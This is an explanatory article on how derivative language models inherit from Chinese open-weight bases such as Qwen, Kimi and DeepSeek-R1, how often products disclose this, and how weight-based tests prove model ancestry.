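# Tracing the National Origin of AI Models Through Fine-Tunes, Merges and Distillations

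## What does one model inherit from another?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify within the terms of a licence. Several widely used families come from Chinese developers: Qwen from Alibaba, Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Zhipu AI, and the models of DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. Developers in other countries further train, combine, compress and rename these models, and build products on them. A model made from another model is called a derivative. A government or company that wants to exclude Chinese models from some use must decide which derivatives count as Chinese and how to identify them.

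Each method of deriving one model from another passes on something different. DeepSeek's R1, a model released in January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, has derivatives of two kinds. Perplexity, an American search company, trained R1 further and published the result as R1 1776. DeepSeek made the smaller R1-Distill-Llama-70B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training models from Meta and Alibaba on text that R1 had written.

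### Weights, tokenizer, training

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) defines a language model as an architecture and its parameters. The architecture sets the number of layers, their width, and which operations the model performs in which order. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers those operations multiply by. R1 has 671 billion of them. A model also has a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

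A model's weights are random before training. The first training run, by far the most expensive, has the model predict the next token over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath R1, was trained this way on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. All training after this run is called post-training, and it takes two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with the desired answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and adjusts the weights towards those that earn a higher score. DeepSeek alternated the two to turn V3-Base into R1.

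The term "base model" can be misleading because, in discussions of ancestry, it means the model someone started from, even if that model had already been post-trained. For example, the base model of R1 1776 is R1, which was already post-trained.

### Methods that keep the weights

Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights, on a smaller and chosen dataset. All of the weights are free to move. How many do depends on the kind of training, as Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found when they compared published models before and after each stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of them where they were. One of their cases was R1-Zero, a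 sibling of R1 that DeepSeek made from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone: after more than 8,000 training steps, 86% of its weights still matched V3-Base. (R1 also went through supervised stages, so that figure does not carry over to it.)

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, even when it changes nearly all of them. A fine-tuned model therefore keeps its base's architecture, normally its tokenizer, and almost everything the base learned in its original training. For example, Perplexity's *R1 1776* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes the model as R1 post-trained to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, with reasoning scores on a par with the original. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, and the same page lists eleven further fine-tunes of R1 1776 and twelve compressed copies.

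Continued pre-training uses the same method as the original pre-training, next-token prediction on a large body of text, but starts from the weights of a trained model. Meditron-7B, for instance, is Meta's Llama 2 after long further training on medical text. Continued pre-training is not sharply distinct from fine-tuning, but it uses larger datasets and can change the weights more.

A low-rank adapter leaves the base weights frozen. For a given weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer computes with W + BA when the model runs. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072, under 1% as many. The adapter file does nothing on its own, so its dependence on a particular base is fairly obvious. But anyone can add BA to W permanently and publish the merged weights, which look like those of any other complete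 model.

In its simplest form, quantization involves no learning. It rounds each weight to a coarser scale so that the model needs less memory. For example, 70 billion weights take about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 70 gigabytes at 8. DeepInfra, a company that rents out access to models, offers *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B* at 8-bit precision. Its weights differ from the ones DeepSeek published, and the rounding can lose some of what the model learned, but everything that remains comes from the original.

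### Merging

A merge combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, without new training. In the simplest version, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, set out for any number of models, each weight of the new model is a weighted average of the weights in the same position in its parents. For two parents:

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' complete lists of weights, and α, between 0 and 1, is the first parent's share.

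The other common formula works with differences. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a base model's weights θ₀ from those of a fine-tuned version and called the result a task vector, τ. It records what the fine-tuning changed. One can scale several such vectors and add them all to the base, which gives the form that appears in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025):

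θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ, where τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

The multipliers λᵢ set how much of each fine-tune's change goes into the merge. Suppose a single weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.54 in one fine-tune and 0.47 in another, so the changes are +0.04 and −0.03. The merged weight is 0.51 if both multipliers are 1, and 0.505 if both are 0.5. The second result is the plain average of the two fine-tunes, because the base cancels out whenever the multipliers sum to 1, leaving a weighted average. The multipliers can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency.

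Merging models takes little skill or hardware. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard tool, MergeKit, which is designed to run even on a laptop without a graphics processor. It loads the parent models, matches their blocks of weights by name and applies the rule the user has picked (*LLMTailor*, 2026). Instead of averaging weights, it can also stack whole layers from different models into a deeper model. Each layer is then an exact copy, inside an architecture that neither parent had.

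Averaging needs parents with identical architectures, since otherwise their weights have no matching positions. The parents usually also need a common base, because the internal units of a layer can be put in any order without changing what the network computes, provided their connections move with them. Even ten units have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and real layers have thousands of units. Two networks that started from different random weights end up with unrelated orderings, so averaging them position by position blends unrelated features, and the result is normally useless. Fine-tunes of one base keep its ordering. Their weights are also close together, which helps because, according to a bound given by Song and Zheng, the average of two models has an error at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² above the mean of the parents' errors, where L limits how sharply the error surface curves and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖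 is the distance between the parents.

Models that don't share an ancestor can sometimes be merged. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, reorder the units of one network so that it interferes as little as possible with the other, then add the weights. They used this method to merge a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. But their experiments use small image classifiers, which are far smaller than a language model with billions of weights. For now it is reasonable to expect that the parents of an averaged language model descend from the same initial training run. Mixing Llama with Qwen will generally require a method other than averaging.

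*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes a merge within the R1 family. TNG, a German consultancy, combined R1 with V3-0324, DeepSeek's March 2025 update of its non-reasoning model, and published one of the results as R1T-Chimera. TNG assembled the model, but all its weights derive from DeepSeek's. The team also varied R1's share of the merge to test when the model would keep R1's habit of writing a marker to close its reasoning before it gives the answer. They began each response with the opening marker and counted how often the closing one followed. The closing marker generally did not appear when R1's share was below about 0.504, and usually did from there upwards. General reasoning ability rose smoothly with the share. This is one pair of parents and one habit, but it shows that "40% R1" need not mean 40% of R1's behaviour.

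### Methods that pass on no weights

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For the R1 distills, Guo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples, most of them generated by R1. The students inherited none of R1's weights. DeepSeek's model card lists their base models, including Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Describing R1-Distill-Llama-70B only as "distilled from R1" therefore omits that it is a fine-tuned Llama model.

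A model can gain substantial ability from training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher model, and the resulting version solved 47.0% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which started from the same weights but was trained on R1's outputs, solved 72.6%.

Distillation can also happen unintentionally. Guo and colleagues report that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. R1 was built on V3-Base, so it may also have learned from American models, to an unknown degree.

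A model inherits the least when it reuses only another model's architecture. A developer can copy DeepSeek's published design, set its weights to random numbers and train it on other data. The new model inherits engineering decisions, some of them valuable, but nothing that DeepSeek's model learned from text. Because MergeKit can also stack copied layers into a new shape, comparing designs gives only weak evidence for or against descent.

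### Four answers to "where is it from?"

A model's origin can mean where its weights were first trained, who taught it, who trained it last, or who sells it. The table gives these details for the four main members of the R1 family, with one supplier for each.

| Model | First trained the weights | Teacher | Trained it last | Supplier (example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | No separate teacher | DeepSeek (China) | NVIDIA (US) |
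| R1 1776 | DeepSeek (China) | No separate teacher named | Perplexity (US) | Perplexity (US) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Meta (US) | R1 (China) | DeepSeek (China) | DeepInfra (US) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Alibaba (China) | R1 (China) | DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek (China), as a free download |

Only the Qwen distill has the same country in every column. The supplier is perhaps the least informative of the four columns. NVIDIA offers R1 to customers on its *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* page, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. But Perplexity had modified the model it put on its own Sonar platform, eWeek reported.

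Longer chains are easy to find. Perplexity describes its *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* as a Llama version distilled from R1 1776, and the metadata lists R1-Distill-Llama-70B as its base. Meta, an American company, trained those weights first, followed by DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and then Perplexity, which is American. Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own machines, includes a 4-bit copy in its *r1-1776* listing, so a fourth company has altered the weights without training them.

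All of these developers documented what they did, but their records do not fully agree. For the smallest Llama distill, with 8 billion weights, DeepSeek lists the base as Llama-3.1-8B, while NVIDIA lists the Instruct version, which Meta had post-trained. The mistake is harmless here, but a developer who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could leave the base-model field blank.

That leaves two separate questions. The first is whether anyone can prove a model's descent when its label is missing or false, using the weights if they are public or the model's answers if they are not. The second is whether descent affects what the model does. R1 1776 has DeepSeek's weights, but Perplexity trained it to stop behaving like R1 on certain subjects. R1-Distill-Llama-70B has none of DeepSeek's original weights, but it got its style of reasoning from R1. Proving either model's descent would not establish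 how it behaves, and a test of its behaviour might identify the wrong parent.

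## How many products are built on Chinese models, and how many say so?

No public register records which model runs inside which product, so nobody knows how many products are built on Chinese models. Researchers instead count how often people download open-weight models, how many new derivatives name them as a base, and how much text they process on services that publish their traffic. Chinese models lead on most of these counts, but the counts don't measure how many products use a model. The products whose underlying model is publicly known are few enough to examine one by one.

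### Downloads, derivatives and traffic

Most of the figures come from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models there. It also includes data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to models from many suppliers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 851,000 models of every type, including image and speech models. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, gives another estimate.

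| Count | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| New derivatives of those models | February 2026 | 70% |
| Tokens from the leading open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% |
| Downloads of new models of all types | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% |
| Downloads on the leading model-sharing site | The year before the House report | 41% |

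The 56% figure comes from Lambert and Brand, who counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. They count every request for a model's files as a download. A test script that fetches the same small model every night therefore adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that copies a model to its own servers and uses it to serve millions of customers may add only one. As a result, small models dominate the count. By May 2026, Qwen3-0.6B, one of Alibaba's smallest models, had 108 million downloads, while Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that underlies at least one well-known American product, had 11.7 million.

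The Chinese lead also comes largely from one company, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads. Qwen models do best at small sizes. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as the next model. Each model is counted under the nationality of the organisation that released it, so DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B counts as Chinese even though Meta first trained its weights.

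The derivative count is more useful for tracing ancestry. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, when Qwen alone had 69%. February may have been an unusually strong month for Qwen because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 then, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025. Lambert and Brand excluded models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer, but some spam got through their filter in 2024.

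Only the OpenRouter figure measures use. Among the ten most used open models each month, Chinese models went from 2.8% of the tokens to 72.7% in 14 months. The data don't show how much work goes to closed models such as Claude or GPT. The shares are also volatile, as when Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and it had 27.2% of the tokens by January. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has pointed to rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter as a sign of Chinese dominance, according to The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because they considered its users and selection of models too narrow, and its traffic skewed towards models that customers cannot reach through another service.

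Longpre and colleagues' figure of 17.1% measures something different from the 56%. They counted each user at most once a day for each model, and only about a fifth of the downloads in their data were for text-generating models. Their year of data also ended before most of the growth. In Lambert and Brand's data, over 90% of the downloads of Chinese models came after March 2025. Longpre and colleagues describe a way of crediting a download to the developer of the base model, but the 17.1% appears to credit whoever uploaded the file. lmstudio-community, a volunteer group that repackages other people's models, has 16.4% of the downloads. Unaffiliated individuals and international online groups together have 58%, and an unknown part of that must be Qwen and DeepSeek models under other names. Even on this count, China was ahead of the United States, which had 15.8%.

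The House chairmen's figure of 41%, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays, falls between the two. The exact share depends on choices of this kind. Still, it seems safe to conclude that developers who start from an open language model now start from a Chinese one more often than not, and usually from Qwen. These shares don't measure how many of those developers sell the result.

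### How derivatives name their parents

The count of derivatives depends on labels that uploaders write themselves. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's parent in the base-model field, which is in the header of the model's documentation page, or model card. The site then adds a tag that links the two models and labels the relation as a fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to trace family trees across 1.86 million models. The tree of IBM's granite-3.1, for example, contains 146 derivatives over five generations, and in other trees some models are nearly 40 generations down. One missing tag near the top of a tree would detach everything below it, because a model with no stated parent looks like an original.

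A third of the models had no model card. Laufer and colleagues found that models with known relatives almost always have one, but this finding is nearly circular because uploaders state the relation in the card's header.

When the header is missing, a simple program can still find a model's parent about half the time by searching the rest of the card for the names of other models. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports that this method found the right parent for 54.3% of 2,055 derivatives with known parents, from a dataset that omits the headers.

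Other metadata fields have gaps too. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models and found more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation blank. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and its configuration file, which software needs to load the weights. Adding the predictions raised the number of lines of descent they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788. The links between parents and children were already in the data, however, and the classifiers do not find a parent that the uploader left out.

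A configuration file sometimes reveals a model's parent by accident. Ajibode and colleagues print the file for a model called rockchatbot, and it still contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. Anyone who wanted to hide the connection could delete that line.

Several other clues on a model's page fade from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-to-child steps, usually towards looser terms and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's. Model cards shrink to about half their length, and derivatives list fewer languages, most often English. The page of a Qwen fine-tune may therefore carry a licence that Alibaba did not choose and not list Chinese among its languages.

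Automatically generated documentation has the same gaps. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software that went into a product, and the House chairmen want buyers to have one. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an existing tool to generate such lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, out of 2.94 million on Hugging Face. The tool draws on what is already on the site, so it cannot supply details that the uploader never wrote down. Every list had the fields that the format requires, but details that belong in the model card, such as datasets and limitations, were often thin or absent.

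These figures all measure how often developers leave the parent blank. It is much harder to find out how often a stated parent is false, or how many apparent originals have a parent, because someone would have to test the weights of a large sample. The true Chinese share of derivatives could also be higher than 70%, if developers who build on Chinese models are more reluctant to name the base than those who build on Llama.

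For many commercial products the tags don't help at all, since the company never uploads its model.

### Products that named the base, and one that did so late

Some companies disclose from the start that they build on a Chinese model. When Harvey, an American company that makes AI software for lawyers, launched its Tenet model, it named Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the base. Companies that sell access to other developers' models have little reason to hide them, because customers choose a model by its name. KrASIA, a business news site, reported in late 2025 that the American companies Vercel and Cerebras were offering GLM-4.6, and that Together AI, also American, was offering Alibaba's Qwen-3-Coder.

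In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the code editor Cursor, launched Composer 2 as its own model without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5. A developer known as Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat, by sending Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes network requests along and lets its user read them. One outgoing request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The first part plainly stands for Kimi K2.5, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation of reinforcement learning.

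That advice shows how much the discovery depended on luck. The internal name was only a label, which Anysphere could easily have changed. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Anysphere soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The case is certain because Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed it within hours. Co-founder Aman Sanger also acknowledged that leaving the base out of the announcement had been a mistake.

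Moonshot posted that it was proud to have provided the foundation, and that Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. VentureBeat nonetheless raised the possibility that Anysphere had not at first met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.

Robinson also said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. If so, Anysphere used roughly three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot had, far more than an ordinary fine-tune uses. But Anysphere started from Kimi's weights, and computing measures the effort spent on training, not how much of the original model remains afterward. Reinforcement learning can leave most weights unchanged, as it did in R1-Zero. The figure also comes from the company itself, which had an interest at the time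 in making the base look small.

### Two suspected cases

Suspicion about Cursor had started earlier. In the autumn of 2025 Anysphere released the first Composer, and at about the same time Cognition released SWE-1.5, a model for its rival coding tool Windsurf. KrASIA reported that both "were actually running on Chinese-made AI systems". Its evidence is much weaker than the evidence about Composer 2 and differs between the two models.

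The evidence that Composer has a Chinese base is that developers in several countries saw Chinese text in the code it produced. This is a reason to look further, but little more, because a model from any country can produce Chinese text if it was trained on some or distilled from a Chinese model. The text also doesn't show which Chinese model might be the base. The later discovery that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model makes a Chinese base for the first Composer more plausible, since it shows that Anysphere was willing to use one, but a company can change its base between versions.

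The evidence for a Chinese base model is stronger for SWE-1.5 than for the first Composer. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), the developer of GLM, reposted Windsurf's launch announcement with congratulations, and KrASIA writes that Windsurf then confirmed Z.ai as the supplier of its core model. KrASIA doesn't quote Windsurf, however, and a clear statement from the company would settle the matter, as Robinson's did for Composer 2. Z.ai's note is suggestive on its own, but Z.ai gains from the association and, having published its weights, would not necessarily know who uses them. It seems fair to say that SWE-1.5 is probably built on GLM and that the first Composer may be built on a Chinese model.

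### Airbnb and DoorDash

Anysphere sells a model under its own name. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models inside services whose customers have no reason to think about models. This became known because executives at both companies talked about it.

Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the two House chairmen gave this remark as the main reason for concern when they opened their investigation the following April. On July 6, 2026, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang described his company's automatic code reviewer in a public post. The reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. DoorDash's researchers said this arrangement performed better and cost less than the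 previous one, which used only Anthropic models. HaystackID's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection into a Governance Test* notes that the chairmen wrote to DoorDash 25 days later, and Tolomia's *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash* (2026) reports that their letter cited Fang's post.

The investigation produced the most detailed figures on any American company's use of Chinese models. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day.

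DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to more than trivial use, which by its definition meant spending $5,000 or more to run them. That is a low threshold for a company of DoorDash's size, so the 25 may include minor uses. DoorDash said it could drop most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one model, which it had embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months.

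These numbers come from the companies' own answers to Congress and are probably sound for those companies, but they don't support an estimate for the whole economy. The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China chose three companies that were already under suspicion or had spoken openly, and Bot Mutiny quotes their description of the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The chairmen also wrote the report to warn against Chinese models. In its foreword they correctly note that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Composer 2 is a good example, but the observation doesn't establish how often this happens.

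DoorDash's code reviewer also shows why a count of products would be hard to define. It uses Kimi, a Chinese model, for some requests and an American model for others, and the company can change the division at any time. Whether the reviewer is "built on" Kimi depends partly on the definition.

### Why companies say little, and why payments reveal little

Sanger said Anysphere's silence was an oversight. VentureBeat inferred other motives. Investors had valued Anysphere at $29.3 billion as a company that does its own AI research, and building on another developer's model makes that story less impressive. Business and government customers also increasingly ask where a supplier's technology comes from. The inference is reasonable, but no document or statement from the company supports it.

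A company that speaks up can also expect attention from Congress. Chesky and Fang each made a favourable public remark about a Chinese model, and each remark ended up in a congressional inquiry. Other executives may well conclude that they should keep such remarks to themselves. (Silence did not protect Anysphere, which received one of the committees' first letters in April.)

Companies have used the models despite all this. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) shows that even the chairmen, in their letter to DoorDash, acknowledged the models' attractions, including lower costs and greater customisation. Anysphere may also have had few alternatives in early 2026. The largest of Google's open Gemma 3 models had 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion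 for Kimi K2.5, and VentureBeat suggests that this was too few for long programming tasks.

Payment records often won't reveal undisclosed use of an open-weight model, because a company can run the model on its own or rented machines without any contract with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none of them, IANS reported. Airbnb pays service providers in the United States for the computing it uses to run Qwen, so its accounts would show no payments to Alibaba's model business, however many guests the assistant answered.

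Even a commercial arrangement can be hard to recognise. Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models from many developers, so the invoices may not have included Moonshot's name.

A company's internal records are more informative. DoorDash could name 25 model families because it knew, at least roughly, what each had cost to run. Any company that tracks its computing by model could make a similar list, but outsiders see it only if the company volunteers it or an authority asks for it.

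Licences may eventually create records of who uses Chinese models. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the foreword by the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China. Both parties would then have a record of the agreement. But these records would cover only users who come forward, and companies that already have older weights can keep using them under the old terms.

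## Can ancestry be proved from the weights?

Ancestry can usually be proved if the weights of both models are public. White-box tests, which read the weights, rely on the random numbers used to start training from scratch. Two developers who each train from scratch draw different random numbers, and training does not make a weight in one model more similar to the weight in the same position in the other. A developer who fine-tunes starts from another model's finished weights and changes them slightly.

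Two models' weights can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. For two independent random lists of 7 billion numbers, it would typically be within about 0.00001 of zero. Training gives unrelated models some features in common, which can raise the figure, but fine-tunes stay far closer to their base. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B with the base model that Alibaba had post-trained to make it, and found that the typical weight matrix differed by 9.4% of its size. Eight community fine-tunes differed from the same base by 0.09%.

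### Comparing matrices directly

The simplest test computes the distance or cosine similarity between each matrix in one model and the matching matrix in the other. This works well for an ordinary fine-tune that nobody has tried to hide.

Comparing weights directly fails when someone reorders the units inside a layer, which changes the position of every weight but not what the model computes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that the measured similarity fell clearly, most of all when the reordering affected the channels that run through the whole model.

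Direct comparison also has no obvious cut-off, because some fine-tunes are further from their base, in raw distance, than some unrelated models are from each other.

### Quantities that survive reordering

HuRef, a 2024 method, replaces the raw weights with combinations of them that stay the same when the weights are reordered. It relies mainly on the attention layers, where the query matrix Q and the key matrix K determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A third matrix, the embedding table E, holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

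Suppose someone reorders or rotates the model's internal channels by a matrix U. To keep the model working, they must change all three matrices together:

Q′ = UQ, K′ = UK, E′ = EUᵀ

The product E′Q′K′ᵀE′ᵀ then equals EQKᵀEᵀ, because each U is multiplied by its transpose and cancels. Doubling Q and halving K also leaves the product unchanged. Each entry describes how strongly one token attends to another in that layer, which is a property of the model's behaviour and doesn't depend on how its developer numbered the channels.

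*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says HuRef then turns these quantities into an image so that people can compare models by eye. The method relies mainly on the underlying numbers to tell models apart. An adapted version separated all 29 pairs of models in a test reported in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026).

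### Comparing activations

*REEF* (2024) compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes text. The tester feeds the same sentences to both models and records the activations at a chosen layer. With 200 sentences, this gives a table of 200 rows for each model, X and Y. After subtracting each column's average, the tester computes a score called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

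CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. The score is high when sentences that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's. The models can have different widths, and reordering their units doesn't change the score.

But unrelated models also learn to treat similar sentences similarly. *FNF* (2026) found high CKA scores even between models that clearly had no common origin. CKA also failed to reveal that SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer model, descends from the 32-layer Mistral-7B. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran *REEF* on 34 models, *REEF* ranked the right parent first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. It is therefore useful for shortlisting possible parents, but a high score alone proves little.

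### A test with a p-value

None of these scores comes with an error rate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) supplies one by treating the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. Under this definition, two models with separate random starts count as independent even if they were trained on identical data or one was distilled from the other.

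The p-value comes from the same symmetry that prevents direct comparison. The numbering of a layer's units is arbitrary because the usual training algorithms treat all units alike. If two models are independent, shuffling the first model's units should therefore have little effect on how similar it is to the second. The tester makes 99 shuffled copies of the first model and measures how similar each one is to the second. If the original is more similar to the second model than all 99 copies are, the p-value is 1/100.

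Shuffling a model millions of times to get a smaller p-value would take too long, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut. They pair each unit of a layer in one model with the most similar available unit in the other. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, each unit generally pairs with the unit of the same number, whereas the pairing is random if the models are independent. A rank correlation between the pairing and the original numbering gives a p-value for each layer, and a standard formula combines these p-values into one.

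They tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and every related pair gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest value their software could represent at full precision. One of these models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion further tokens, 37.5% as many as in Llama 2's original run. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

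Similar training did not produce false positives. Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens, the shortcut gave p-values of 0.82 for weights and 0.14 for activations.

Shuffling the units of a derivative would still hide it from this version of the test. A more robust version relies on two matrices found in many models, called gate and up, whose units must be in the same order. The tester matches the units of one model to those of the other, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This also works between models of different shapes. It lacks the mathematical guarantee, but across 141 pairs of independent models the results were spread about as evenly between 0 and 1 as true p-values would be.

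A significant result shows that two models are related, but it doesn't identify the parent. The two could be parent and child, or both could be fine-tunes of a third model. If one descends from the other, release dates will often show which is the parent.

### Retrained, pruned and expanded models

Ritch compared several methods on a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs include ordinary fine-tunes, models after continued pre-training, pruned models (with layers or units removed to make them smaller) and mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few for each token. A developer can create such a model by upcycling, which means copying an ordinary model's weights into the experts and training further.

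The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair looks more similar than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Related pairs found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Weights, after matching layers | 1.000 | 100% |
| Spanner (Ritch) | Invariant quantities, on shared tokens | 0.991 | 96.7% |
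| HuRef | Invariant quantities | 0.957 | 86.7% |
| Direct cosine similarity | Raw weights | 0.86 | 43% |
| *REEF* | Activations | 0.778 | 30% |

AWM's developers assembled the benchmark, so it may favour their method. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) explains that AWM matches up the two models' layers and then applies CKA to their weights. AWM needs both models to have the same tokenizer. Spanner missed two pairs labelled as related, but one of those labels appears to be a mistake. The benchmark lists Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of an NVIDIA model whose model card lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

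Spanner expresses the distance between two models as an angle, from 0 for identical weights to about 1.571 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.141 for 59 fine-tunes, 1.441 for nine models after continued pre-training, and 1.568 for independent models. Long retraining can therefore move a model almost as far from its ancestor as an unrelated model would be, so a distance just below the maximum is not enough by itself to establish whether two models are related.

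Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, obtained much stronger signals from the embedding table. The method takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain and finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. If one model descends from the other, that rotation should be close to a simple reordering of the n channels. A number c measures how close it is, with n as the maximum. The p-value then satisfies, approximately:

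log p ≤ log(n!) − c²/2

The n! term corrects for having picked the best of all n! possible reorderings.

Zhang tested whether a new tokenizer would hide a model's ancestry by discarding the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, giving the model another tokenizer and training it on 12 billion tokens. This model has 896 channels, so c must exceed about 102 to indicate a relation. After 1.6 billion tokens c was 94.5, and the test found no relation. After 3.3 billion the new embeddings had learned to fit the old layers, and c was 179.6, which gives a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

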